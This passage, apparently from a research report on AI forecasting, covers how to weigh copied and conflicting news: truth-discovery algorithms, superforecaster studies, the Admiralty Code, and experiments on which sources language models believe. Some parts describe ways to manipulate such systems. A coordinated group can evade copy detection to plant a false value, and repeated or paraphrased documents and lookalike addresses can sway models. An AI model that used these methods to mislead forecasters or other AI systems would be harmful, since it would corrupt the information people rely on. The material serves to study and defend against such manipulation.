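With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and k = 10, these factors are 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2. If the prior probability of copying is 20%, five shared truths raise it to 38%, while four shared truths and one shared error raise it to 95%.

A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so k = 1 and a shared error has a factor of just 4.2. A forecaster should therefore compare incidental details, such as the size of the loan or the spelling of the lender's name. Dong and colleagues add that a common error, such as an outdated figure, is weaker evidence of copying than a rare one.

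The method has a serious weakness when applied to news. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that it fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then have few errors in common. A wire agency is normally accurate, so its clients could look independent until it gets a story wrong. If five clients ran that story, the method would count it as five independent reports. The survey also describes methods that track how sources change over time. A site that regularly revises its figures just after another site does is probably copying it. With news, the credit line and publication time may reveal copying with less effort.

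### Estimating sources and facts together

Finding shared errors requires knowing which claims are false, and that depends partly on knowing which sources copied others. Truth-discovery algorithms deal with this circularity by estimating the facts and the sources in turn. Dong and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with five sources (A to E) that list the employers of five database researchers.

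| Researcher | True employer (sources that gave it) | False answers (sources that gave them) |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | MSR (all five) | none |
| Stonebraker | MIT (A, C, D) | Berkeley (B), MS (E) |
| DeWitt | MSR (A, B) | UWisc (C, D, E) |
| Halevy | Google (A, B) | UW (C, D, E) |
| Carey | UCI (A) | AT&T (B), BEA (C, D, E) |

Only source A is right throughout. Sources D and E copied from C, and E added a mistake of its own. A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

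1. It compares every pair of sources. C, D and E share four or five answers with each other, so it puts the probability of copying at 0.99 for each pair. A and B share three answers and get 0.87, since the algorithm doesn't yet know which answers are true.
2. It counts votes at a discount. The first source for an answer counts as 1, and each later one is multiplied by 1 − 0.8 × (probability of copying) for every source already counted. For Halevy, Google gets 1 + 0.30 = 1.30 votes from A and B. UW gets 1 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 1.25 from C, D and E, so Google wins.
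3. It takes the winning answers as true and compares the sources again. A and B now share only true answers, so their probability of copying falls to 0.18. C, D and E still share false ones, and theirs stays high.

In the second round, Google leads by 1.85 votes to 1.25. The algorithm still gets Carey's employer wrong because A and B disagree about it. A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy, as the average probability that its answers are true, and gives accurate sources more weight. This version corrects Carey's employer in the fourth round. By the eleventh round, it estimates A's accuracy at 0.97 and C's at 0.40.

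Without the copying step, the majority's answers would keep winning in every round. Scored against those answers, C and D are 100% accurate, E is 80%, B is 20%, and A, the only source with every answer right, is 40%. The next round would give C and D even more weight. In one set of simulations, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote.

A coordinated group can also evade the check for copying. Dong and colleagues simulated a group trying to establish one false value against 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 members failed if they copied everything from their leader. When they copied only half of their other values and filled in the rest at random, six members were enough. Four were enough when the leader was accurate on everything else and the others copied 80% of the leader's values. Establishing five false values at once took more than 700 such members,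 but an attacker who wants to move a forecast may need to establish only one false value.

The algorithm helped a lot on real data without an organised attack. Dong and colleagues used listings from 877 online bookstores to identify who wrote various computer science books. A simple vote was right for 71% of the books they checked. Allowing for copying between stores raised this to 83%, and also estimating each store's accuracy raised it to 87%.

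News offers much less to compare. Bookstores list many of the same books, but a dozen articles about one airline may share only a few checkable claims. *VERA*, by Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, notes that judging claims is especially hard in a crisis, when very few observers can report at first. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) objects that these algorithms repeatedly recalculate everything together, while a live system has to decide on one claim at a time. A forecasting system could still run one overnight on its archive, then look up the results when a question arrives.

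### When reports contradict each other

If the newsletter reports that the airline will file and an equally reliable source reports that it will not, the second report has a ratio of 1/7.7. The two ratios cancel, so the forecast should return to the 5% base rate, not go to 50%. Answering 50% would treat the two reports as if together they had multiplied the odds by 19. If 5% is correct, that answer raises the expected Brier score from 0.05 to 0.25.

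"Equally reliable" here means that the two reports' likelihood ratios cancel out, which rarely happens in real disputes. The finance chief's reassurance, for example, has a ratio close to 1. If it is 0.92, the newspaper interview lowers the forecast only from 29% to 27%, even if the newspaper is a much better source than the newsletter. A denial from the banks could lower the forecast much more.

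Language models may not return to the base rate even when reports cancel. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how much weight models kept on their own initial view of an arithmetic problem after seeing an outside answer. Bayes' theorem requires a weight of 1, but the nine models tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. If a forecasting model shrank the log odds of a 5% base rate in the same way, two cancelling reports would leave its forecast between 13% and 36%. The arithmetic result may not carry over to news, but this is easy to test by adding a matched pair of opposed reports.

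When sources contradict each other, a forecasting system also has to consider how reliable each one is. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how language models handle conflicting evidence, treats all documents equally, so it can't distinguish a dispute between two good newspapers from one between a newspaper and a conspiracy website.

A real contradiction means that at least one source is wrong, but trust in both should not always fall. Take Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a reliable source is always right, and suppose an unreliable one answers at random. If each source is 80% likely to be reliable at first, then after a conflict:

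probability that a source is reliable = 0.89 × prior probability of its claim

If the two claims were equally plausible, trust in each source falls to 44%. With a 5% base rate, trust in the source that reported the insolvency falls to 4%, and trust in the other rises to 84%. Both lose trust only if the base rate is between 10% and 90%. In every case the forecast returns to the base rate. The new trust levels should affect only how the forecaster weighs these sources' later claims.

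Dong and colleagues' algorithm also lowers its accuracy estimates for all sources when it has little evidence besides their conflicting answers. It starts all five sources at 0.8, and after one round of conflicting answers it rates them between 0.42 and 0.53. Source A, which made no mistakes, gets 0.52.

### Conflicts that are only apparent

Both reports may be true, in which case neither source deserves less trust. The newsletter may describe a Monday meeting where the banks refused to extend the loan, while the newspaper describes a better offer on Thursday. The forecaster should then give most weight to the later account. One article may report $40 million of cash and another $90 million of liquidity because the second figure includes credit that the airline has not yet drawn. "The airline has filed" and "the airline has not filed" can both be accurate if a foreign subsidiary has gone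 to court and the parent company has not. Which of these facts counts depends on the wording of the forecast question.

Some reports conflict for trivial reasons. *Data Fusion* (Dong and Naumann, 2009) lists typing errors, faulty calculations and variant spellings among the causes. In the table of employers, a source that gives "UW" may mean the University of Wisconsin, which other sources shorten to "UWisc". Dong and colleagues let similar answers partly support each other, which raised accuracy on the bookstore data from 87% to 89%. Doing the same with figures in news stories is risky, because $40 million and $4 million look alike but differ tenfold. Before weighing two conflicting reports, a forecaster should write down the date, entity and definition behind each claim.

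### When to search again

Another search can improve a forecast more than better weighting of the reports already found. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) advise considering the expected value of new information when deciding whether to collect it, and the Brier score makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the forecast is 29%, and a search for the lender's own statements would point to the right outcome 90% of the time. The search would lower the expected score from 0.21 to 0.08, an improvement of about 0.12. A forecaster that had wrongly ignored the newsletter and stayed at 5% would improve its expected score by only 0.06 by correcting its weighting.

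A search can improve the expected score of a well-calibrated forecast p by at most p(1 − p). This limit is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so searches can help most when the forecast is near 50%.

The new source should also be as independent as possible of the existing ones. Broomell and Budescu describe a result by Robin Hogarth that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding the most accurate expert available. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, five analysts whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 1.47 independent ones. Adding five more such analysts raises that to only 1.56, while adding one equally accurate analyst with unrelated errors raises it to 2.47. For the airline, a court register or a loan document is likely to be more useful than a sixth article.

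Sometimes the most useful search is for where the articles already found came from. With a 10% chance that all five warnings share one source, the forecast is 74%. If the forecaster opens the articles and finds the same agency credit on each, the forecast should drop to 29%. If it finds that five reporters each spoke to a different lender, and finds nobody who could have briefed them all, the forecast should rise above 99%.

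## How human forecasters handle unreliable and conflicting reports

Much of what researchers know about skilled human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won a series of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Satopää (2023) counts over 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts across the tournaments in the lecture *Bias, Information, Noise*. One question, from September 2011, was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of the year. Volunteers could read whatever they liked and change their probabilities until a question closed.

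Each year the Good Judgment Project gave the most accurate 2% of its forecasters the title of superforecaster and put them in teams together for the next season. In the second year there were 60 of them in five teams of 12, according to Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting*. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row. If they had reached the top by luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reports that thirty days before the outcome, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.14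 for ordinary trained teams and 0.19 for untrained people working alone.

Mellers and colleagues attribute this accuracy to thinking ability and style, skills specific to the task, motivation, and a good working environment. The working environment may matter most for doubtful news. Members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and question their teammates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Asking a teammate who the "people close to the lenders" are may expose a weak story. But sharing can also spread one person's bad article to all twelve members. Accuracy scores can't show which effect was larger. They also can't separate the team's effect from its members' ability, because superforecasters earned their places rather than being assigned at random.

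### Frequent, small updates

The tournament data show how much forecasters changed their forecasts, but not which articles led them to do so. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast alone on 481 questions. They made an average of two forecasts per question, and a typical change was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, and their typical change was 11 points.

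A rise from 20% to 31% implies a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and a rise from 20% to 40% implies 2.7. Both are far below the 7.7 for the newsletter's story about the airline. (One change may reflect several articles and the passing of time, so these are not ratios for single reports.)

Forecasters who made small, frequent changes had better Brier scores than those who made large, infrequent ones (0.146 versus 0.216), and their calibration error was less than a tenth as large. Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether everyone should react less to the news by recalculating each person's forecasts with every change made up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller changes worsened the final Brier scores by up to 4%, while changes 20–30% larger improved them by 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones.

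Forecasters reacted slightly too little to news on average, but a second test found that their forecasts changed too much. Someone who starts at probability p and follows Bayes' theorem should expect the squared changes in their forecast to add up to p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. The tournament forecasts exceeded this kind of benchmark on average, and only people who made small changes had about the right volatility. Both results could hold if people react too strongly to some news and too weakly to other news, which laboratory experiments also suggest.

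Forecasters who made small changes were more accurate mostly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Those who frequently updated their forecasts started out no more accurate than others but improved more as the deadline approached. A good first forecast also limits the damage from a false report, because the same story moves a forecaster who started from a 5% base rate less than one who started at 50% for lack of a better idea.

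The project's training course was its closest test of a method for handling conflicting news. The project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to the roughly one-hour course, which covered base rates, updating, and how to combine potentially conflicting information from several sources. Atanasov and colleagues report that the course improved accuracy by 8–10%. It also led forecasters to make 12% smaller changes to their forecasts, which accounted for an estimated 29% of its benefit. Because the course taught everything together, the experiment can't show whether the advice on conflicting information helped. Kokotajlo reports that when trained forecasters noted which of the course's principles they had used, only comparison classes (groups of similar past events, which supply base rates) correlated significantly and positively with accuracy.

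The course advised people to average the probabilities that different sources suggest. This works well if the sources are interpreting the same evidence, but it understates the combined weight of independent reports. If two independent stories would each raise a 5% forecast to 29%, together they should raise it to 76%, but averaging gives only 29%.

Atanasov and colleagues also warn that most of the information in the tournament was subtle, such as a shift in public mood. Small updates may work less well where one announcement can settle the matter, as in a clinical trial. Tetlock and Gardner make a similar point in *Superforecasting* (2015). According to Ted Neward's summary of the appendix, good forecasters often make small changes, such as from 0.6 to 0.65, but can also make big jumps when a signal is strong. Anyone who plants a story will try to make it look like a strong signal, so the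 small average change is little evidence of how superforecasters would respond to a planted story.

### Less bias, more information, less noise

Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model, called BIN, that splits forecasting errors into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how closely a forecaster's impressions track the outcome. Noise is variation in those impressions that is unrelated to the outcome.

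Coin tosses can illustrate noise in forecasts. Suppose a forecaster must predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The forecaster learns the result of one of them, along with the result of an unrelated toss, and wrongly believes that both count. The forecast is 1 if both reported tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. These forecasts are unbiased because they average 0.25, the true base rate. Their variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is related to the outcome and 0.125 is noise.

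The example also shows that partly true news can be worse than no news. The misled forecaster, who trusts both tosses, is completely wrong in a quarter of cases, for a Brier score of 0.25. Using only the relevant toss would score 0.125. A forecaster who can't tell which toss is relevant would still do better than the misled one by ignoring both and always answering 0.25, which would score 0.1875.

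In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is above zero. Z* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the forecaster has an impression of it, Z. The three components are:

bias: μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information: γ = covariance of Z and Z*

noise: δ = variance of Z − γ

The forecaster does not know about the bias or noise and reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to forecasts made 30 days before the outcome, on yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days.

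| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |

About 76% of the variation in untrained forecasters' impressions was noise (1.02 out of 1.34), compared with 32% for superforecasters. Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage in Brier score, lower bias for a third, and more information for a sixth. Under the model, superforecasters almost certainly had less noise and more information, but the probability that they had less bias is only 90%.

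Coverage that repeatedly exaggerates the chance of change would bias forecasts, a false story unrelated to the outcome would add noise, and ignoring a true story would reduce information. Untrained forecasters did overestimate the probability of changes in the status quo, which happened on only about 19% of questions. This may be partly because news outlets report threatened changes more readily than continued calm, but the cause can't be determined from the model.

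Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to reducing random error than to "unusually incisive readings of the news", whereas earlier work had stressed that they noticed subtle clues and were not taken in by misleading ones. However, their model counts a reaction to a misleading clue as random error. Someone who ignores an irrelevant rumour and someone who turns hunches into numbers more consistently would both have less noise. The model uses only the final probabilities, so it can't distinguish these skills.

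*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää et al., 2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it leaves in place any error that all the forecasters share, such as belief in the same false story. The BIN (bias, information, noise) model estimates how closely forecasters' impressions agree, but this reveals little about whether a false story misled them, because agreement can come from shared knowledge as well as shared mistakes.

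In about the last ten days before the deadline, superforecasters also tended to push their forecasts for unlikely events too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were trying to finish first, since an extreme forecast usually earns a slightly better score and only occasionally a terrible one. A system trained to imitate those forecasts could react too little to a true report that arrives late. For example, the newsletter's story would raise a 0.5% forecast to less than 4%.

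### Polonium and a reading list

Tetlock and Gardner describe how individual superforecasters worked. In one case the project asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium, a radioactive element, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Arafat had died in 2004, and investigators exhumed his body in 2012. Many people would have answered an easier question instead, such as whether Israel would have been willing to kill him.

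In slides for a talk called *Superforecasting*, Gardner (2016) breaks down the question of whether tests would find polonium in Arafat's remains. The first step is to ask whether scientists could detect polonium after eight years. The isotope, polonium-210, loses half its radioactivity every 138 days, so only about one part in two million would remain. If scientists could still detect it, the answer could be yes because Israel poisoned Arafat, because a Palestinian rival did, or because someone planted polonium on the remains.

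Planted evidence would make the answer yes even if nobody had poisoned Arafat, because the question was about what the tests would find. Forecasters need to judge separately whether a suspicious report is true and whether it would count toward resolving the question. A fabricated article about the airline would not make it insolvent, but a false report might be enough if the question were whether a major newspaper would report an insolvency.

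In the book, superforecaster Bill Flack noticed that the Swiss team had postponed its results to do more testing. He had learned that lead in a body can decay into polonium, and that scientists need extra time to rule this out. The delay therefore suggested that the team had found polonium. But it could have had many other causes, so Flack raised his forecast only to 65%. Even if his forecast had been 55% before, that increase implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

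The Swiss team did find polonium, at levels at least 18 times normal, The Washington Times (2013) reported. Experts disagreed about what this meant. One British forensic scientist told Al Jazeera it was the "smoking gun". But Scientific American's *No Firm Proof That Arafat Was Poisoned* quotes another scientist who saw no such proof in the report, partly because some samples contained much more lead-210 than polonium-210. The French investigators later concluded that Arafat had died of natural causes. These accounts conflict over the cause of death, which the question did not ask about.

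The other case is Doug Lorch, a retired computer programmer. Lorch worried about reading only people who shared his views, so he built a database of hundreds of sources, from the *New York Times* to obscure blogs, and labelled each by political leaning, subject and region. He then wrote a program that chose what he should read next and favoured variety. Lorch had the project's best individual score in the second year. Kokotajlo gives it as 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is 0.07 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

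A program that brings in articles with a different slant should help with slanted coverage. It wouldn't necessarily help with copying, since left-wing and right-wing newspapers can both print the same agency report. Including obscure blogs could increase the number of fabricated articles a reader sees. We can't tell from one very good forecaster's score how much the program contributed.

A superforecaster interviewed by Kokotajlo said that teams commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against whatever the group currently thinks. This may help when a whole team believes a false story, because a red team would start with the article that everyone accepts, while the AIA Forecaster's supervisor starts from disagreements.

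These are success stories that Tetlock and Gardner chose for a book, and the tournament studies did not control what anyone read. To measure resistance to misleading news, researchers would have to give superforecasters matched true and false reports of known origin and record how far each one moved their forecasts. The tournament studies did not do this, so superforecasters' skill with planted or contradictory reports is an inference from their habits and scores.

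### Discounting an unreliable report

Laboratory experiments do control what people read, though usually with students and invented problems. Psychologists began by asking how much less a report is worth when its source is sometimes wrong. Schum and Du Charme (1971), in *Comments on the Relationship Between the Impact and the Reliability of Evidence*, worked out the correct answer. Suppose an event has probability p₁ if a hypothesis is true and p₂ if it is false, and a source reports correctly with probability r whether or not the event happened. The likelihood ratio of a report that it happened is:

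(rp₁ + (1 − r)(1 − p₁)) / (rp₂ + (1 − r)(1 − p₂))

A confirmed refusal by the banks to extend the airline's loan has a likelihood ratio of 8, because p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.1. If the only evidence of the refusal is a report from a source that is right 70% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.8.

In *Inferences Based on Unreliable Reports* (1971), Snapper and Fryback found that people tended to work out what the evidence would be worth if it were certain, then multiply by the source's reliability. In this example that gives 8 × 0.7 = 5.6, which is too high.

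| Source is right | Correct likelihood ratio | Shortcut | Correct forecast from 5% | Forecast using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 8.0 | 8.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 4.1 | 7.2 | 18% | 27% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 5.6 | 9% | 23% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5% | 17% |

A report from a source that is right half the time gives no information, yet the shortcut still more than triples the forecast. The error is worse for rare events. If only 8% of failing airlines and 1% of surviving ones had a loan called in overnight, a confirmed case would again have a likelihood ratio of 8. A report from a source that is right 90% of the time would have a ratio of 1.5, because most such reports would be false alarms.

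Some people don't discount unreliable reports at all. In *The Best Guess Hypothesis in Multistage Inference*, Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) described people who decide which event probably happened and then reason as if it certainly had. An AI forecaster can make the same mistake when a summariser drops an article's attribution.

These experiments found that people give unreliable evidence too much weight. But in older experiments with perfectly reliable evidence, such as coloured balls drawn from an urn, people usually revised their beliefs too little, a finding that Atanasov and colleagues trace to Ward Edwards. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed that both errors occur because people respond mainly to how striking the evidence is and pay too little attention to how trustworthy it is. They would therefore overreact to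 a dramatic rumour and underreact to a dull but reliable court record.

People also give less weight to useful evidence when it comes mixed with useless facts, an error called the dilution effect, which Tetlock and Boettger studied in 1989. A reader who sees the newsletter's story among ten articles about the airline's new uniforms may react to it less than a reader who sees it alone. This could look like scepticism towards a weak source, but the reader would discount a good source in the same way. An experiment on doubtful news should therefore keep the amount of surrounding text constant.

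### Conflict and repetition

People dislike contradictory sources, even when the contradiction leaves them no worse informed. *Conflict Aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared two equally believable sources that gave conflicting messages with two that gave the same vague message, which left the same possibilities open. In the airline example, one newspaper might report that the banks had refused and another that they had agreed, or both might report that the banks could do either. People preferred the vague agreement and considered the conflicting sources less credible.

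A reader who reacts this way may lose trust in the source that was right. The preference could also reward outlets for being vague, because a newspaper can avoid being contradicted by reporting only that "talks continue" instead of making a clear claim.

Agreement between reports can also mislead people. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people several articles that supported the same conclusion. For some readers the articles drew on different original sources, and for others they all relied on one. Across four experiments, readers were equally confident in both cases. This was true even of people who had just said that several independent sources are more believable than one repeated source.

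In *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) questioned whether people are entirely mistaken when they trust one repeated source as much as several independent ones. Even if articles cite different experts, readers could reasonably suspect that the experts all used the same data. The illusion appeared again when the experiments left this unclear, but people were more confident in the independent sources than in the repeated one when the experiments made clear that the original sources had separate data.

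So people can take independence into account, at least when someone points it out. News articles seldom point it out, and five stories may quote five analysts without mentioning that all five attended the same briefing. The reply also suggests that forecasting teams could improve their forecasts by writing the original source of each claim next to it. A general warning about copied news would probably help less, given how little the principle helped people in the first set of experiments.

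People could also become somewhat more confident in independent sources, as they did in the 2022 experiments, and still be far from the right forecast. In the airline example, five independent warnings justify a forecast above 99%, while five copies of one warning justify 29%.

### Reputation against track record

Forecasters can judge a source by its status or by its past accuracy. Önkal, Gönül and colleagues called these presumed and experienced credibility in *Evaluating Expert Advice in Forecasting* (2017). In four experiments, they compared the weight people gave to an adviser's forecast with the weight given by a control group that had no information about the adviser's credibility.

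| What people knew about the adviser | Effect on the weight they gave the advice |
|---|---|
| High status | No increase |
| Low status | Decrease |
| Good record | Increase |
| Poor record | No decrease |

The most worrying result for news is that people gave an adviser with a poor record as much weight as one they knew nothing about. If readers treat news outlets the same way, an outlet could keep its influence after publishing a series of false stories.

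An adviser's record made a significant difference when the adviser had high status, but low status tended to cancel out the benefit of a good record. Readers may therefore give a small trade newsletter that has correctly predicted many insolvencies less attention than its record justifies. The comparison is only suggestive, because an adviser gives a forecast, while a newspaper usually reports a claim that the reader must turn into a forecast.

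The effect of low status fits the experiments by Collins and colleagues, in which people believed claims less once they learned that the claims came from an unreliable source. People may find a label easier to use than a list of past errors, but a label is also easier to fake.

### The Admiralty Code

Intelligence services have formal procedures for doubtful reports. The best known is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed around the Second World War and NATO countries still use in various versions. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

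| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The ratings for a source's reliability and a claim's credibility are supposed to be independent. A trusted agent may pass on an improbable rumour (A5), and a known liar may report something that other sources have confirmed (E1). Separate ratings let a reader see whether the source or the claim is weak. They could also help forecasters avoid counting a claim's improbability twice.

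Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, argue that systems for grading sources by letter hide subjective judgment instead of guiding it. The labels have no agreed numerical meaning, so one officer's "usually reliable" may be another's "fairly reliable". A single letter also treats reliability as a fixed trait, although a source may know much about one subject and little about another. For example, an airline's finance chief is an excellent source on last month's cash balance but a poor one on whether the company will survive.

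News reports are also hard to grade because they often pass through several people. If a careful newspaper quotes the finance chief, the letter grade could apply to the newspaper, the reporter or the finance chief. An A for the newspaper would mean that the quotation is accurate, but that is little help if the finance chief would have sounded calm whether or not there was a problem.

The top credibility rating depends on confirmation by other sources, and official definitions usually require those sources to be independent. An officer who can't see where the other reports came from may count copies of the same report as confirmation. The rating also depends partly on whether a claim fits what the officer already believes, so early reports of a real surprise will tend to get low ratings.

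Studies of how people use the code support several of these criticisms. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), Baker, McKendry and Mace found that most ratings from US Army exercises had a matching letter and number, such as B2 or C3. Some correlation is natural, because good sources tend to provide good information. But if the two ratings nearly always match, the second adds little, and officers may be recording one general impression twice.

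Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked army intelligence officers to express the ratings as probabilities. Their answers varied widely, so two officers could agree that a report was B3 and still disagree about how likely it was to be true.

*Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) tested how professional analysts judge information when its letter and number ratings conflict. The analysts saw many combinations of ratings and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. As the gap between the two ratings grew, they agreed less with each other and were less consistent with their own earlier answers to the same combinations. The samples were small, but the result is a problem for the code because these mixed cases are the reason it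 has two ratings.

The code has no rule for combining the letter and the number. An analyst could judge both an A5 and an E1 report "about even", or follow the letter in one case and the number in the other. The "cannot be judged" categories, F and 6, come last in their columns, so a reader may take them as the worst ratings, although they only mean that the officer lacks information. In the 2023 experiments, analysts placed them between the positive and negative ratings.

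Irwin and Mandel recommend replacing the verbal scales with a numerical probability that the information is accurate, and revising it when new information arrives. A number is easier to check against later events, and two analysts can see how much they disagree. But forecasters need to know what the number already includes. An analyst who gives the newsletter's story a 30% chance of being accurate has probably already considered how rarely banks refuse such loans. A forecaster who then adjusts that 30% for the base rate of refusals would count the base rate twice.

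## Which sources and documents language models believe

A language model that forecasts from article summaries usually doesn't grade the reliability of each one, as an intelligence officer would. To find out which sources influence its answer, researchers change the documents and see how the answer changes. Most of these experiments use factual questions with known answers, and only a few use forecasts.

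### Relevance and signs of credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for web pages on each side. They gave a model one passage supporting yes and one supporting no, in both orders, and told it to answer from those passages alone. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported. The five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude Instant, are all long out of date.

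Passages closer in meaning to the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. To test whether relevance was the cause, Wan and colleagues had a model edit the passages. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references or extra information tended to make no difference or to lower the win rate. But adding a single line at the top stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

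If AI forecasters behave the same way, a blog post titled "Will the airline file for insolvency by 31 December?" has an advantage over a court notice that never uses those words. The study's passages came without web addresses or publication dates, so it could not test whether a publisher's name matters.

### Publisher names

A source's name does affect which claims models believe when the sources are of different kinds. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables of facts about an invented person, company or place. The tables differed in one detail, such as the location of a headquarters. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured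 newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

The effect almost disappears among real news outlets. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, for numbers such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a given year. They then told the model that a named outlet had reported a figure, ranging from a third of the true value to three times it, and asked again. The 132 outlets differed in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a composite of existing ratings. When two outlets made the same claim, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet only 51–52% of the time. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity.

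Newer models were better at judging the claims but not the outlets. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when an outlet contradicted them, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, but for both models the correlation between the outlet's reliability and the size of the change in the answer was about 0.03. The models could partly tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones, since their own reliability ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the composite, but they made little use of this when answering. Even when a prompt made them rate the outlet before answering again, the correlation between reliability and the size of the change rose only to 0.09.

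These two studies are compatible if models can roughly tell which kinds of source to trust but can barely tell which newspapers are better than others. The models in the first study also had no prior knowledge of the invented facts, so the source could influence their answers more. A forecasting model like this might discount an anonymous post about the airline's banks, but it would probably give a trade newsletter with an excellent record no more weight than one with a poor record.

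Source preferences can also affect which articles a forecaster opens. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. When an item from a favoured source met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source, the models still picked the favoured source's item about two-thirds of the time. Putting a favoured source's name on an item made the models more likely to pick it.

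*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that preferences for particular sources were strong in large models and similar across models. Using several models is therefore unlikely to cancel them out. Models also treated a brand's name and its web address alike if the two looked similar, which suggests that a lookalike address could benefit from a model's preference for the real newspaper.

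### Repetition and order

Schuster and colleagues also repeated the claim from a social media account, the least trusted kind of source, and set it against a government agency's claim.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| One table, naming two accounts | 6 points |
| Two identical tables, each naming a different account | 34 points |
| Two identical tables, both naming the same account | 30 points |

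Showing the same account's table twice made every model favour that account over the government agency. A second named account had little effect unless its text also appeared separately, so the models responded mainly to how often the text appeared. If the same holds for news, five summaries of one agency report would move a forecaster much more than one summary that lists five outlets.

Rewording the copies does not solve the problem. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their first answer to a controversial question. The documents either came from different web pages or were paraphrases of a single page. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer on 64% of questions with different pages and 76% with paraphrases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so on 63% and 70%. With only one or two documents, different pages changed Llama's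 answer more often than paraphrases did, but this reversed as the number of documents grew.

Part of this gap may come from the writing. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and they may have been clearer than the web passages, most of which Naphade graded as weak evidence. A fairer comparison would paraphrase the different pages too.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes another experiment, CUE-R, in which duplicating a document left overall accuracy unchanged. The duplication could still have changed individual answers, because copies of true documents can help as often as copies of false ones hurt.

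The order of the documents had a smaller effect. When Naphade gave Llama one document supporting its first answer and one contradicting it, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep that answer if the supporting document came first. Repetition also had less influence on Llama when the documents disagreed, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

### Analysis that looks rigorous

In 2024, adding references did little to make a passage more persuasive. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that current models respond strongly to a plausible description of methods and statistics. They wrote workplace conversations in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest, and Pradhan and Goley varied how that source presented its claim. They measured its influence as:

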